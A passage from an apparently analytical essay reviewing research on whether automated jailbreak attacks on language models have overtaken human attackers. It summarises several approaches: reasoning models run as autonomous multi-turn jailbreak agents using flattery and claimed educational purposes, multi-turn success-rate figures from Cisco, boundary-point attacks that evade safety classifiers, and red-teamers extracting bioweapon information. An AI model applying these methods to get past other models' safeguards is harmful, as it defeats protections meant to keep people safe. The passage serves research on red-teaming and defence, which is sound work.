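Unlike Li and colleagues' programs, newer ones can hold a conversation. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models a system prompt telling them to jailbreak another model, then let them run without further human input. Each attacker tried 70 harmful requests on each of nine target models, with ten turns per attempt. Three models judged the replies, and two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also among the targets. Only a detailed answer that a layperson could follow counted as a success.

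For 68 of the 70 requests (97.14%, the headline success rate), at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded at some point in ten turns. The results for individual models are more informative. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got answers to 90% of the requests from at least one target, while Qwen3 235B got answers to 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 answered 90% of the requests for at least one attacker, GPT-4o answered 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet answered 3% (two requests). When the researchers asked the questions directly, no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than about 4% of them.

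The attacking models failed in ways that a person probably wouldn't. Qwen3 often explained its strategy to the target, and sometimes slipped out of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had succeeded and withdrew on ethical grounds. The models mainly used flattery and claimed an educational purpose. These methods largely followed the suggestions in their system prompt, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond it.

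The study had no human attackers for comparison, so it can't show that models have become better at jailbreaking than humans. It does show that by August 2025 someone with no special skill could jailbreak several widely used chatbots by having a model conduct the whole conversation. The attacking model can also be small. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes "investigator" models with only about a billion parameters that could jailbreak much larger models after being trained to do so.

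Multi-turn attacks still work on more recent models. Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. They wrote their report, *Proprietary Problems*, for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems. The table shows the success rates for some of the models.

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
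| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Spreading an attack over several turns usually helped the attacker, sometimes a great deal. But all three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. The two tests used different sets of attacks, which may account for part of the difference. Conley and Chang chose many of their prompts because they were effective, and they tested the models without the filters that a finished product would have.

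In a July news story, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Constantin (2026) reported that Cisco researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The success rates of up to 88% in the headline match the figure for Grok in the May report. That report covers many kinds of request, so the 88% shouldn't be read as a success rate for biological weapons queries on these three chatbots.

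Cisco compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over several messages. It did not compare human attackers with automated ones, but its figures suggest that the extra messages could explain much of the human advantage in Li and colleagues' study.

### Whether automation has overtaken people

The best evidence that automated attacks have caught up with human attackers comes from attacks on strong classifiers. The attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* uses only whether the classifier flagged each query. The paper describes it as probably the first fully automated attack to find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. It also got past GPT-5's input classifier without the human-written attacks that AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer needed as starting points.

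*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the same attack on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% of the attacks got past the classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. That loss matters because a jailbreak can make a model's answers too poor to be of much use to the attacker. No other jailbreak in the comparison combined such high evasion with so little loss of ability on all three models.

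These results show that a program can now beat some of the best defences in use, if it has enough attempts. Nobody set human attackers the same task, so the results don't show that the program is better than people. The attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries from accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost many accounts. A skilled person might need far fewer attempts.

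The 29 scenarios give some support to the view that human invention still matters, since people found a way through every time and the search did not. But the search program dates from 2025 and had one run per scenario. FAR.AI's finding that an expert could do much better than its toolkit alone is some newer support, but the expert was learning from the toolkit's results, so this is evidence for combining people and programs.

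Professional red-teamers already combine manual and automated attacks. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute trying to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. They first asked in various ways. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually answered. The Institute's published times for finding a jailbreak, such as the six hours for GPT-5.5, may therefore reflect automated work as well as human skill.

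AI companies still pay for human attackers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan held its public prompt-injection contest repeatedly between late 2025 and August 2026, in partnership with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Reflection and other developers were also sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on working products. These companies could run automated attacks on their own models, so they presumably expect people to find attacks that programs miss. They may also want many new attacks to train their defences on, which a crowd could provide even if programs were just as good at finding them.
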